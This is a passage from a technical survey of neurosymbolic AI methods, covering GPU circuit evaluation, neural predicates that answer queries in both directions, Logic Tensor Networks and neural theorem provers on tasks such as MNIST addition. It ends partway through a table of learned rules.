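Much recent work moves circuits from ordinary processors to GPUs, the chips that train neural networks. GPUs are good at doing many identical operations at once, but the circuits are irregular, so *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) sorts a circuit into layers whose operations can run side by side. One pass through the training data took DeepProbLog 242 seconds for one-digit addition and 323 seconds for two-digit addition. With KLay on a GPU, each took 1.3 seconds. KLay speeds up evaluation but doesn't make the circuits smaller, and they had 776 nodes for one-digit addition, 12,660 for two digits and about a million for three.

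Later systems extend this approach. *Lobster* (2025) runs whole logic programs on GPUs, and *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) supports several kinds of logic in one framework using GPU circuits. *REASON* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware that is 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and small embedded GPUs. Using a GPU doesn't guarantee a speedup, however. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026), a company white paper, reports that storing circuits made training on MNIST addition 2.7 times faster, but that its exact inference is slower than the existing ProbLog software.

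Approximate methods save time by leaving out part of the calculation. *Scallop* (2023) presents a language in which every derived fact carries a tag. The user chooses what the tags record, so the same program can compute truth values, probabilities or gradients. A popular setting keeps only the k most probable proofs. With k = 1 in the worked example, the probability of the sum 7 would fall only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. But the reading 5 + 2 would disappear, so image A would be a 3 with certainty once the sum is known. An explanation based on the remaining proof would not show that image A could also be a 5.

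*A-NeSI* (2022) goes further by training additional neural networks to estimate the result of the inference. This is fast, but it puts a learned estimate in the part of the system that was supposed to be readable.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the logic and limits the error. It fixes one digit at a time and stops exploring a branch as soon as the outcome is certain. In the worked example, it could start with A = 3. Adding B = 4 gives the right sum, so the probability is at least 0.72. Adding B = 2 gives the wrong sum, which rules out 0.08. The cases with A = 5 are still unexplored, so the probability must lie between 0.72 and 0.92. The search can stop there with a correct interval or continue until it reaches the exact value, 0.74.

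On two-digit sums, the exact version of DPNL needed 0.03 seconds of reasoning per training example, against 0.48 for DeepProbLog. DeepProbLog timed out on three-digit sums. On four-digit sums, exact DPNL took 6.1 seconds per example, while a time-limited version took 0.27 seconds and was nearly as accurate (82.7% against 83.2%). On eight-digit sums, the exact version did not finish. The time-limited version averaged 72% accuracy, with large differences between runs, and A-NeSI reached about 70% in less than a fiftieth of the reasoning time. Exact inference has therefore advanced by only a digit or two on this task, and *Casper* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) still describes a stark trade-off between existing methods that give guarantees and those that scale.

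## Can a neural predicate be made to answer queries in every direction?

DeepProbLog's network can turn an image into a digit but not a digit into an image. The query `addition(img3, Y, 7)` therefore fails even after logical inference establishes that Y must show a 4. Hinnerichs and colleagues replace the classifier with a joint model of images and digits. They train it on a single type of query, in which the images are known, and test it on queries in which an image is unknown.

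### One prototype per digit

Their neural predicate has three learned parts. An encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder network turns a code back into an image. Together they form a variational autoencoder. The third part is a set of ten prototypes, one for each digit, each of which is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over codes. Codes near the centre of the prototype for 3 should decode into typical threes, and codes further out into more unusual ones.

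Together, the parts define the joint probability of an image X and a digit d:

p(X, d) = ∫ p(X | z) p(z | d) p(d) dz

Read from right to left, the formula describes how the model generates an image. The model samples a digit d according to how common it is, draws a code z from that digit's prototype, and decodes z into an image. The integral adds up the contributions of all the codes that could have produced X.

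If the image is known, as in `digit(img, 3)` or `digit(img, D)`, the encoder computes its code and the program compares that code with the prototypes. Suppose all digits are equally common, all prototypes have a standard deviation of 1, and the code is at distance 1 from the centre for 3, at distance 3 from the centre for 8, and far from the other centres. The height of a Gaussian at distance r is proportional to e<sup>−r²/2</sup>, so 3 is e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times as likely as 8, and the image is a 3 with probability 0.98.

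If the image is unknown, the program runs the model forwards. For `digit(I, 3)`, it draws a code from the prototype for 3 and decodes it. For `digit(I, D)`, it can do the same for each digit in turn. The addition query no longer gets stuck, because `digit(Y, 4)` can now use the prototype for 4 to generate a new picture for Y. Repeating the query gives a different picture of a 4 each time.

### Training the prototypes

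The integral covers every possible code, which makes it too expensive to compute directly. Training therefore maximises a quantity that is never larger than log p(X, d):

log p(X, d) ≥ log p(d) + E<sub>q(z|X)</sub>[log p(X | z)] − KL(q(z | X) ‖ p(z | d))

Here q(z | X) is the encoder's output, a distribution over the codes that might fit the image. The bound follows from multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral, then using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

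The first term depends only on how common the digit is. The second is high if the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The last term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the digit's prototype. For two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and centres a distance r apart, the divergence is r²/2, so an image of a 3 whose code is centred 3 units from its prototype incurs a penalty of 4.5. The sign of this term is inconsistent in the paper's appendix. It must be negative, because a positive sign would reward the encoder for moving images of 3 away from their prototype.

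On the addition task, where the digits themselves are hidden, the logic program fills the gap as it does in DeepProbLog.

The model relies on five assumptions, each with its own limits:

- Every image shows exactly one digit from a known list. A letter A has no right answer, and although its code might be far from all ten prototypes, nothing guarantees that.
- The digit affects the image only through the code. The decoder isn't told which digit to draw, so if the prototypes for 4 and 9 overlap, a code drawn for a 4 can come out as a 9.
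- One Gaussian is enough for each digit. Some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without, and a single bell shape has to cover both styles and whatever lies between them.
- The encoder's distribution is a good stand-in for the true distribution of codes given the image. If an image could be either a 1 or a 7, the true distribution may have two separate peaks, which a single Gaussian can't represent.
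- Different images are independent once their digits are known. The generated 4 will therefore not match the handwriting of the 3 that the user supplied.

### What the experiments found

The new predicate is almost as accurate as DeepProbLog's on the usual tasks. It classified 98.4% of digits correctly, compared with 98.7% for DeepProbLog, and got 94.2% of additions right, compared with 95.6%. Each training step took about twice as long.

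For queries with an unknown image, Hinnerichs and colleagues report what they call generative accuracy. They give each generated image the label of the closest training image, then use that label to check the answer. The system scored 88.1% when asked for digits, 81.5% on addition and 62.2% on four-digit addition, although it had not been trained on any of these queries. Roughly one generated digit in eight was wrong, whereas the same predicate misclassified only one real digit in sixty.

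Generative accuracy is also a lenient measure. Even a blurred image that no person would accept as a digit has a nearest neighbour in the training set, so it can still count as correct. A model that memorised one good picture of each digit and returned it every time would score 100%. A high score is therefore some evidence that the generated images resemble the right digits, but not that they are legible or varied.

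### One relation, two procedures

The program runs the encoder if the image is known and the decoder if it isn't. To the user, `digit` looks like a single relation, but two functions that run in opposite directions implement it.

A predicate can use different procedures for different queries and still give consistent answers. An arithmetic predicate that accepts any one of three numbers as the unknown could add in one case and subtract in another, and its answers would agree because subtraction exactly reverses addition. Similarly, if Prolog returns "horse" for `is_bigger(X, dog)`, then `is_bigger(horse, dog)` is true. The decoder and encoder aren't guaranteed to agree in this way, because training encourages agreement but doesn't force it. A user could ask for a picture of a 4, then ask which digit the picture shows and be told that it is a 9.

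The system could classify each generated picture and discard those that don't match the request. This would remove visible contradictions, but not pictures that the encoder and decoder both get wrong.

The design gives users something new to inspect. They can decode the centre of a prototype to see what the model treats as a typical 3, or draw twenty samples to see how much variation it allows. Hinnerichs and colleagues didn't test whether this helps people understand the model. They also didn't test their other main argument for declarative systems, that users can change the knowledge without retraining. Their experiments support the narrower claim that a predicate trained in one direction can give mostly correct answers in the other.

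### SLASH: one model for every probability

SLASH, the language that marks known and unknown arguments with plus and minus signs, avoids contradictions differently, by deriving all its answers from one distribution. Its probabilistic circuit computes p(X, C), the joint probability of an image X and a class C. Summing this over all classes gives p(X), and dividing the joint probability by p(X) gives p(C | X).

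Skryagin and colleagues train SLASH with a two-part objective: one part for answering logical queries correctly, and another for giving the training images a high probability. The second part supplies information about images that a classifier never learns, but it lowers accuracy. On MNIST addition, SLASH scored 95.3% with a circuit, compared with 98.8% with an ordinary network.

The joint model is most useful when part of the image is missing. *SLASH* (2021), an earlier paper on the language, describes an experiment that removed pixels from the digits:

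| Pixels removed | DeepProbLog | SLASH with a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 80% | 76.1% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| 97% | 32.5% | 82.6% |

With 97% of the pixels removed, about 24 of the 784 remain. SLASH adds up the probabilities of all the values the missing pixels could have had, while DeepProbLog treats them as background. Some of SLASH's advantage therefore comes from being told which pixels are missing. DeepProbLog's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points in the last row.

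Approximation can also make circuits much less accurate. When Skryagin and colleagues kept only the ten most probable solutions to each sum of four digits, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 33.0% with a circuit but stayed at 98.8% with a neural network. They explain that circuits learn some wrong digits early in training and then reinforce them. Discarding only the least likely 1% of each predicate's probability kept the circuit's accuracy at 94.9%.

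For more complicated images, SLASH can place a circuit on top of a neural network. The circuit then models the network's codes instead of the pixels, so p(X | C) describes which codes are likely for a class, and there is no decoder to turn them into a picture. On two datasets of simple geometric objects, this design predicted the objects' attributes better than a purely neural baseline, with average precision of 95.0% against 85.3% on one and 93.5% against 90.2% on the other. But in the most realistic test, which asked questions about 80,178 real-world images, Skryagin and colleagues replaced the circuits with ordinary classifiers, which only compute p(C | X) and so can't answer in several directions.

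### VAEL: changing the program

VAEL generates images, whereas SLASH gives their probability. Misino, Marra and Sansone (2022) trained VAEL on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side, with each picture labelled with the sum of its digits. An encoder turns each picture into a code with two parts. One part sets the probabilities of the digits in a ProbLog program, and the other captures everything else, such as handwriting. To generate a picture with a given sum, the program selects two digits that add up to it, and the decoder draws them. VAEL's decoder receives the digits as input, unlike the decoder in the prototype design.

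Misino and colleagues used a separate digit classifier to check the pictures VAEL generated. VAEL generated each picture together with a sum, the classifier identified the digit in each half of the picture, and the result counted as correct if the two digits added up to that sum. VAEL scored 79.2%, while a comparable image generator without a logic program scored 51.4%. When predicting the sum of a given picture, VAEL scored 84.8% and the other generator scored 52.8%. The logic also reduced the need for training data. VAEL predicted 44.5% of sums correctly with 10 training pictures for each pair of digits, while the other generator predicted 12.1% correctly with 100 per pair.

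Misino and colleagues then changed the knowledge after training, which Hinnerichs and colleagues argue for but do not do. They replaced addition in the program with multiplication, subtraction or powers, and VAEL generated pairs of digits with the requested result without retraining. This works because the decoder receives only the two digits and doesn't depend on the operation that selected them. They show example pictures but give no accuracy figure for the new operations.

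They repeated the exercise with scenes from a small video game where a character moves around a 3 × 3 grid. VAEL learned from pairs of pictures labelled with a single move, such as "down". With a new program, it drew the character following a shortest path from a given starting picture. For single moves, its generative accuracy was 81.4%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so some runs went much worse than others. The generator without logic scored zero because it drew the background without the character.

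### DeepSeaProbLog: images inside the rules

In VAEL, the logic program chooses the digits, but a decoder outside the program draws them. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (De Smet, Marra and colleagues, 2023) brings the image codes into the program. Its language, DeepSeaProbLog, extends DeepProbLog to continuous quantities. For example, a network can predict a temperature as a Gaussian, and a rule can test whether the temperature is below zero. An image's code is also continuous, so rules can refer to it and pass it to a decoder.

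De Smet and colleagues trained a program on 30,000 pairs of digit images labelled with their difference. It could then generate pairs with a given difference. It could also generate the missing image when given the other image and the difference, a query it hadn't been trained on. It drew the missing digit in the handwriting of the given one by reusing the part of that image's encoding that captures style. The prototype design can't do this, because it treats the two images as independent.

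Before the program learned from differences, however, De Smet and colleagues trained its classifier on 256 individually labelled digits to avoid what they call degenerate solutions. Each new type of query also needs its own handwritten rule. The rule for a missing left-hand digit is to classify the right-hand image, work out the other digit, take the style from the known image, and decode. The networks need no further training, but a programmer has to choose the direction. With the prototypes, by contrast, the original addition rule covers both directions.

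The four approaches compare as follows:

| System | Training data | What it can return when an image is unknown | Test of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLASH | Images with answers to logical queries | Probabilities of images or codes | Accuracy with missing pixels |
| VAEL | Pictures of two digits with their sum | Pictures for a given sum, or for a new operation after a change of program | 79.2% for sums, examples for new operations |
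| DeepSeaProbLog | Pairs of images with their difference, plus 256 labelled digits | Both images, or one to match another | Examples only |
| Prototypes | One type of query, with the images known | An image for any argument of the existing rules | 88.1% for digits, 62.2% for four-digit addition |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and so do the methods of judging a picture.

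### Later work

Most newer systems have kept the one-way predicate. *EM-NeSy* (2026) describes the neural component of a state-of-the-art system as a network that predicts a distribution over symbols from the raw input. In *XLOG*, the programmer declares a network's input variables, output variable and possible labels, and the system answers a query by running the network from input to output. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) compares several systems and includes a DeepProbLog program for a task about coloured shapes, which takes the images as given and treats the answer as the unknown.

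Progress on new kinds of query has come mainly from the logic. *DeepSWIP* (2026) adds counterfactual questions, such as what would follow if the object in a picture were a sphere. The networks run once on the picture to estimate the object's shape, size and colour. The program then replaces the shape with "sphere" and derives the consequences, so no network has to process an altered picture. The system in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) learns to find and classify several objects in a scene when trained only on the final answer. It is meant to support new queries and rules about those objects, but again the networks only turn images into symbols.

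Some researchers work in the opposite direction, from symbols to data. *Pre-Training Meta-Rule Selection Policy for Visual Generative Abductive Learning* (2025) studies image generation guided by logical rules. In one example, the symbol is a video game character's position and the rest of the picture is style. The paper calls such logic-based models an emerging research topic.

*Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design* (2025) moves from images to the search for candidate drugs. A symbolic learner produces a logical description of what is wanted, and a neural network generates examples that satisfy it. This resembles the query `digit(I, 3)`, with a description in place of the digit. The description also provides a test separate from the generator, which the digit systems lack because no one can write a rule for what makes an image a 3. But the test is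 only as good as the description, and the paper notes that the symbolic learner may also get the description wrong.

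## How do Logic Tensor Networks query and constrain a network?

Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) use logic to describe the network itself, whereas DeepProbLog and its relatives pass a network's outputs to a program that derives an answer from them. With an LTN, a user can write a formula such as "every striped horse is a zebra", measure how close it is to true for a trained network, and then train the network further to bring the formula closer to true. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) introduced the method in *Logic Tensor Networks*, and Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) describe a fuller version in a paper with the same title.

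### Real Logic

The formulas are written in Real Logic, which looks like ordinary first-order logic, with "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists". The difference is that every symbol also stands for something numerical:

- A constant, such as the name of one image, stands for a list of numbers, such as its 784 pixels.
- A variable stands for a finite list of examples, such as all the images in the training set.
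- A function computes numbers from numbers. It can be a network that predicts the price of a house.
- A predicate such as `zebra(x)` is usually a network whose output lies between 0 and 1.

The predicate's output is its truth value, which Badreddine and colleagues interpret as the system's degree of confidence. Fuzzy operators then compute the truth value of a longer formula from those of its parts. The paper recommends the product operators:

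| Formula | Truth value | If a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a | 0.2 |
| a and b | ab | 0.4 |
| a or b | a + b − ab | 0.9 |
| if a then b | 1 − a + ab | 0.6 |

The table agrees with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1. The operators vary smoothly between those values, so it is possible to calculate during training how a small change in the network would affect a formula's truth value.

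These numbers resemble probabilities but don't always follow the rules of probability. Suppose a network gives an image 0.8 for "3" and 0.2 for "5". In DeepProbLog the digits exclude one another, so the image is a 3 or a 5 with probability 1, whereas the product "or" in LTNs gives 0.84. In return, LTNs avoid the computationally demanding task of counting possible worlds, because the value of a formula depends only on the values of its parts.

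### "For all" and "there exists"

A formula about all examples needs a way to combine many truth values into one. For truth values u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>n</sub>, Badreddine and colleagues compute "for all" as

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − u<sub>i</sub>)<sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here 1 − u<sub>i</sub> is the amount by which example i falls short of full truth, and p sets how strict the formula is. Suppose p = 2 and three examples have truth values 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. They fall short by 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and the squares are 0, 0.01 and 0.25. The mean of the squares is about 0.087, its square root is 0.29, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.71. With p = 1 the result is the plain mean of the truth values, 0.80. With p = 6 it is 0.58, and as p grows it approaches the lowest truth value, 0.5.

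The exponent also determines how much each example influences training. With p = 1, the examples at 0.9 and 0.5 have equal influence. With p = 2, the worse example has five times as much influence as the other, and with p = 6 it has over 3,000 times as much. Badreddine and colleagues therefore usually train with a low p, so that a few outliers don't dominate, and query with p = 5, so that exceptions are visible in the result.

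"There exists" uses a similar formula, ((1/n) Σ u<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>, which approaches the highest truth value as p grows.

### Training on formulas

In an LTN, a user writes both labels and rules as logical formulas. To train a classifier A, the user writes "for all positive examples x, A(x)" and "for all negative examples x, not A(x)", and can add background knowledge as further formulas. Another aggregator combines the truth values of all the formulas into one satisfaction score, and training adjusts the network's parameters to maximise that score.

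For MNIST addition, the formula is that for every training pair of images x and y with sum n, there are digits d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> that add up to n and for which `digit(x, d1)` and `digit(y, d2)` hold. LTNs learned this about as well as DeepProbLog. After 30,000 examples, LTNs got 98.0% of sums right and DeepProbLog got 97.2%. After 3,000, the figures were 93.5% and 92.2%. But LTN training got stuck at the start in about one in five runs, and the LTN figures are averages over the best 10 of 15 runs.

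The truth values in this task are harder to interpret than the accuracy. In the earlier DeepProbLog example, the sum was 7 with probability 0.74, which came from only two of the eight possible pairs of digits, 3 + 4 (0.72) and 5 + 2 (0.02). Applied to the values of all eight pairs, "there exists" gives 0.09 with p = 1 and 0.51 with p = 6. If the network were certain of a 3 and a 4, the value with p = 6 would still be only 0.71, because the other seven pairs would be false. The sum 0 has only one pair, so certainty about both digits would give 1. A user therefore can't compare these scores across sums as if they were probabilities.

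### What a user can ask

Badreddine and colleagues distinguish four types of query to a trained network:

| Query | Example | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is every blue crab male? | How nearly a formula holds on the examples already loaded |
| Value | What numbers represent this person? | What the network has learned about an object, or what a function returns for it |
| Generalisation truth | Is each of these new crabs blue? | Whether a learned predicate or rule carries over to unseen examples |
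| Generalisation value | What are these new houses worth? | What a learned function predicts for unseen examples |

All four kinds of query need the examples as input. If `x` is a variable that stands for a list of images, `digit(x, 3)` returns one truth value for each image. A user can pick out the threes from these values, but the query can't generate a new image of a three. LTNs are declarative in that users can query them with formulas nobody planned for, but their neural predicates, like DeepProbLog's, usually run only from input to output.

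The crab queries come from an experiment on 200 sets of body measurements, in which a network learned to predict colour and sex. Its knowledge base contained the labels and two rules: no crab is both blue and orange, and none is both male and female. During training, Badreddine and colleagues tracked three formulas outside the knowledge base. "Every blue crab is not orange" moved towards true, while "every blue crab is orange" and "every blue crab is male" moved towards false. The "not orange" result is less informative because, under the product operators, the formula has the same value for each crab as the training rule that no crab is both colours: 1 − ab, where a and b are the truth values of "blue" and "orange". The formula about males is a better test because no rule covered it.

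Another experiment used a contradictory knowledge base. It describes 14 people in two groups, with facts about who smokes, who is friends with whom and, for one group only, who has cancer. The rules include "smokers have cancer" and "friends of smokers smoke", but two of the listed smokers don't have cancer, so ordinary logic can't satisfy all the facts and rules at once. The LTN satisfied them approximately. It predicted cancer for the smokers in the group without cancer facts, slightly altered the given facts about the two smokers without cancer, and partly ignored the rule about friends. A user who adds a rule that conflicts with the data will therefore get no error message, and has to query the facts and rules afterwards to see which ones the LTN didn't fully satisfy.

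A value query in this experiment returns the five numbers that represent a person. Badreddine and colleagues plotted these numbers and found that a straight line seemed to separate smokers from non-smokers. But the numbers have no names, so a user still has to work out what they mean.

### Does a formula follow from the rules?

A truth query evaluates a formula on one trained network. A user may instead want to know whether the formula follows from the knowledge base, meaning that every network that satisfies the rules also satisfies the formula. Querying one trained network can give the wrong answer to this question, as Badreddine and colleagues show with the single rule "A or B".

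The statement A doesn't follow from this rule, because A could be false and B true. Their LTN starts with both truth values, a and b, at 0 and maximises a + b − ab. Raising a or b helps equally, so they rise together until both reach 1. This happened in all ten runs, and anyone who then queried A would have concluded that it follows.

The method searches for a counterexample. The optimiser lowers the truth value of A while a penalty keeps the satisfaction of the knowledge base at 0.95 or more. It soon finds the case where A is 0 and B is 1, which refutes the claim. If the search finds no counterexample, the method treats the formula as following from the knowledge base, but this isn't a proof, since the optimiser may have missed one. The result also concerns the rules rather than the trained network. If a formula does not follow, a user who wants it to hold can add it to the knowledge base.

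### Querying a network, then changing it

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2024) uses LTNs in a cycle of training, querying and further training. The paper applies this cycle to GoogLeNet, an end-to-end image classifier that had an output for "zebra" but none for "stripes" or "horse family". To add predicates for the missing concepts, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. Each probe was trained on 150 images that showed its concept and 150 that didn't.

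The formula "every striped member of the horse family is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez then gave the network a picture of a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with a brown striped coat. The probes detected both stripes and a horse-like animal, so it was unsurprising that the network classified the quagga as a zebra.

To change this, they added a probe for black-and-white objects and a rule that a striped member of the horse family is not a zebra unless it is black and white. The rule's truth value rose from 0.09 before retraining to 0.94 after five iterations. For the quagga picture, "zebra" fell to 0.08 while "striped member of the horse family" stayed at 0.97. Retraining could have satisfied the rule by stopping the network from detecting the stripes, but it changed the classification instead, as intended. This is good evidence that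 the edit worked on that picture. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez don't report how accurately the retrained network classifies other images, so we don't know whether the edit made it less accurate on them.

An earlier paper, *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI* (2021), applied the cycle to fairness, with data on income, credit risk and repeat offending. In the credit example, SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, pointed to possible unequal treatment by gender. The paper sorted women and men into classes by the risk the model assigned them, and added a rule for each class that a woman defaults on her credit if and only if a man in the corresponding class does. Training with these rules changed the network, which could then be queried again to form new classes. *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques applied on Biomedical use case* (2021)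 describes the same cycle with a fairness metric that determines when to stop.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report that the method satisfied fairness metrics on all three datasets without losing accuracy. Wagner (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, adds that the method was more accurate than another constraint-based method and still fair on two common metrics. But if the aggregator is a plain average, the rule only requires equal predictions on average, so it doesn't protect each individual. Other definitions of fairness need other formulas. Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, use LTNs to require that a decision stay the same if the person had belonged to a different group.

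### When added rules do harm

Adding rules can also make a network much worse. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) predicted how a case would turn out from its first few recorded events, using four real datasets: one on hospital patients with sepsis, two on loan applications and one on traffic fines. The rules came from experts or from automatic searches for patterns in the records. One illustrative rule is that patients over 60 who don't get antibiotics within two hours of surgery will have complications.

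The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Every model uses an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences.

| Dataset | LSTM alone | LTN, labels only | LTN, all rules | LTN, selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 70.6 | 69.1 | 18.8 | 75.8 |
| Loans, 2012 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
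| Loans, 2017 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 70.7 |
| Traffic fines | 66.9 | 67.3 | 46.4 | 68.2 |

With all the rules included, the model did worse than the plain LSTM on every dataset and was nearly useless on sepsis. De Santis and colleagues explain that an LTN maximises overall satisfaction, and that it can easily satisfy a rule without learning anything. An "if" formula is true whenever its condition is false or its conclusion is true, so a network that predicts complications for everyone satisfies every rule that ends in "will have complications".

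Their remedy has two stages. For the first five passes through the data, the labels count for 80% of the objective and the rules for 20%. The system then queries each rule on separate validation data and gives it the score

g = s × e<sup>−λv</sup>

where s is the rule's average truth value, v is the variance of its truth values across cases, and λ is 1 or 2. With λ = 1, a rule with an average of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01 scores 0.89, while one with an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2 scores 0.49. The system drops rules below a threshold and trains for another 50 passes with the rest. This produced the best F1 score on all four datasets.

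However, the selection favours rules that the network already satisfies after brief training mostly on labels, and drops rules that conflict with what it has learned. De Santis and colleagues motivate their work with safety and compliance rules that must hold even if past data suggests otherwise, and these are the rules the selection is most likely to drop. A rule whose condition is almost never true can also score as well as one the network has learned.

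De Santis and colleagues also tested the models after adding many cases that comply with the rules to the test set. On sepsis, compliant cases made up 4% of the training data and 32% of the test data. The LSTM scored 73.3 and the LTN with selected rules scored 90.0. The outcomes of the added cases agree with the rules, so a model trained on those rules has an advantage. The test therefore shows that rules can make up for scarce examples. The researchers don't measure how often the model's predictions obey the rules.

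### Equivalent formulas, different values

In ordinary logic, "a and a" means the same as "a", and "if a then a" is always true. Neither rule holds under the product operators. If a is 0.5, "a and a" is 0.25 and "if a then a" is 0.75.

The wording of a rule can therefore change both the answer to a query and the effect of training. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three objects, two of which meet a condition. A property has a truth value of 0.7 for one of these two and 0.8 for the other. Under the formula "for all objects, if the condition holds, then the property holds", the third object gets a truth value of 1, and the mean over all three is 0.83. Applying "for all" only to the objects that meet the condition, which they call a guarded quantifier, gives 0.75. This keeps irrelevant examples from inflating the score, but the user has to know that the two versions differ.

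Under the product operators, the fairness rule "the woman defaults if and only if the man does" has the value (1 − a + ab)(1 − b + ab), where a and b are the network's predictions for the two people. If the network predicts 0.5 for both, the value is 0.56, although it treats them identically. If it predicts 0.95 for one and 0.80 for the other, the value is 0.78. Training on this version of the rule would therefore favour confident predictions over equal ones.

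Other operators fix some of these problems and create others. Under the Łukasiewicz operators, another standard set, "if and only if" becomes 1 − |a − b|, so equal predictions always score 1, but "a and a" is 0 when a is 0.5. If "and" instead returns the smaller of its two values, "a and a" equals a, but training adjusts only the smaller value. Badreddine and colleagues prefer the product operators because they work best for training, not because they preserve the most logic.

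When truth values are close to 0 or 1, which is where training pushes them, "and", "or", "not" and "if" agree with ordinary logic, but "for all" may not. Suppose a network satisfies a rule completely on 999 examples and violates it completely on one. The rule is false in ordinary logic, but its truth value is 0.97 with p = 2 and 0.75 with p = 5. A user who needs to know about every exception can leave "for all" out of the formula, so that the same query returns the individual truth values.

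### New inputs

A satisfaction score covers only the examples used to compute it. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez point out that "for all" in an LTN ranges over the available data, whereas in logic it can range over infinitely many objects. In Badreddine and colleagues' design, the rules are also not applied when the network predicts, which it does in a single pass, so its predictions on new inputs can violate them.

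Querying the rule on unseen examples gives an estimate of how often the network will break it, provided that future inputs resemble those examples. Searching for a counterexample can't rule out violations on new inputs, because the search varies the network's parameters and keeps the data fixed. Training an LTN on a rule therefore pushes the network toward following it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

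## How do neural theorem provers prove a query, and do they learn the right rules?

In DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, people usually write the rules. Neural theorem provers can also learn human-readable rules from data. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017, *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*) designed them to fill in facts missing from a knowledge base, such as which continent a country is in.

Prolog can chain several facts together, but it needs symbols to match exactly, so it can't apply a rule about `grandfatherOf` to a query about `grandpaOf`. Link prediction models give every symbol a vector, which is a list of numbers, and training moves symbols with similar uses close together. But these models score each fact on its own, without a chain of steps. A neural theorem prover works backwards from the query, as Prolog does, but compares symbols by their vectors.

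### Proving a query with approximate matches

Consider a knowledge base with two facts and one rule:

```
dadOf(abe, homer).
parentOf(homer, bart).
grandfatherOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y).
```

For the query `grandpaOf(abe, bart)`, Prolog would find nothing, because neither `grandpaOf` nor `fatherOf` matches anything exactly. Rocktäschel and Riedel replace exact matching with soft unification. Variables take values as they do in Prolog, at no cost, but two different names can also match, with a score of

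e<sup>−distance</sup>

where the distance is the one between their vectors. Identical names have distance 0 and score 1. Three modules share the work. The unify module compares two statements, the OR module tries a goal against every fact and rule, and the AND module proves the conditions of a rule one after another.

1. OR tries the query against the left-hand side of the rule. Unify sets X to abe and Y to bart, and compares `grandpaOf` with `grandfatherOf`. If their vectors are 0.1 apart, the match scores e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.90.
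2. AND takes the rule's first condition, which is now `fatherOf(abe, Z)`, and passes it back to OR as a new goal.
3. OR tries this goal against the fact `dadOf(abe, homer)`. Unify sets Z to homer. If `fatherOf` and `dadOf` are 0.3 apart, the match scores about 0.74.
4. AND moves on to the second condition, `parentOf(homer, bart)`, which is a known fact and scores 1.
5. The proof scores as much as its weakest match, 0.74.

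OR also matches the query directly against each fact. Suppose `grandpaOf` and `parentOf` are 1.2 apart, and abe and homer are 0.5 apart. Matching the query with `parentOf(homer, bart)` then gives scores of 0.30 and 0.61, and this second proof takes the lower score, 0.30. The query's score is that of its best proof, which is still 0.74.

A proof's score is that of its weakest match, not a probability, so a proof with one match of 0.74 and nine perfect matches scores the same as a proof with ten matches of 0.74. A proof fails outright only if two statements have different numbers of arguments, the chain exceeds a fixed depth, or the prover would have to use the same rule twice. Such failures are rare, so nearly every query has some proof, however far-fetched, and only the score separates good proofs from bad ones.

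Neural theorem provers come closer to being declarative than a digit classifier does. They answer the query `grandpaOf(Q, bart)` with Q = abe using the same steps and vectors, because the vectors belong to the symbols and not to one direction of the relation. However, they can only return names already in the knowledge base, and Rocktäschel and Riedel's experiments only scored complete facts.

### Learning rules from templates

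To have the prover learn rules, a user supplies templates such as

```
#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y).
```

and chooses how many copies of each to include. The template fixes the shape of a rule and leaves its predicates open. Each numbered slot gets a vector of its own, which starts at random.

Training raises the scores of known facts and lowers the scores of altered ones, in which random names replace the original names. The prover hides each known fact while proving it, since otherwise it could use the fact as its own proof and would learn nothing. Altered facts count as false if they aren't in the knowledge base, although some of them will be true if the knowledge base is incomplete.

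If a rule helps to prove known facts, training moves its slots towards the predicates that make the proofs work. Afterwards the user decodes the rule by giving each slot the name of the nearest predicate. Rocktäschel and Riedel attach a confidence to the result, which is the lowest match score between a slot and its name. They list three rules from a knowledge base about countries:

| Confidence | Decoded rule |
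|---|---|
| 0.90 | `locatedIn(X,Y) :- locatedIn(X,Z), locatedIn(Z,Y)` |
| 0.63 | `locatedIn(X,Y) :- neighborOf(X,Z), locatedIn(Z,Y)` |
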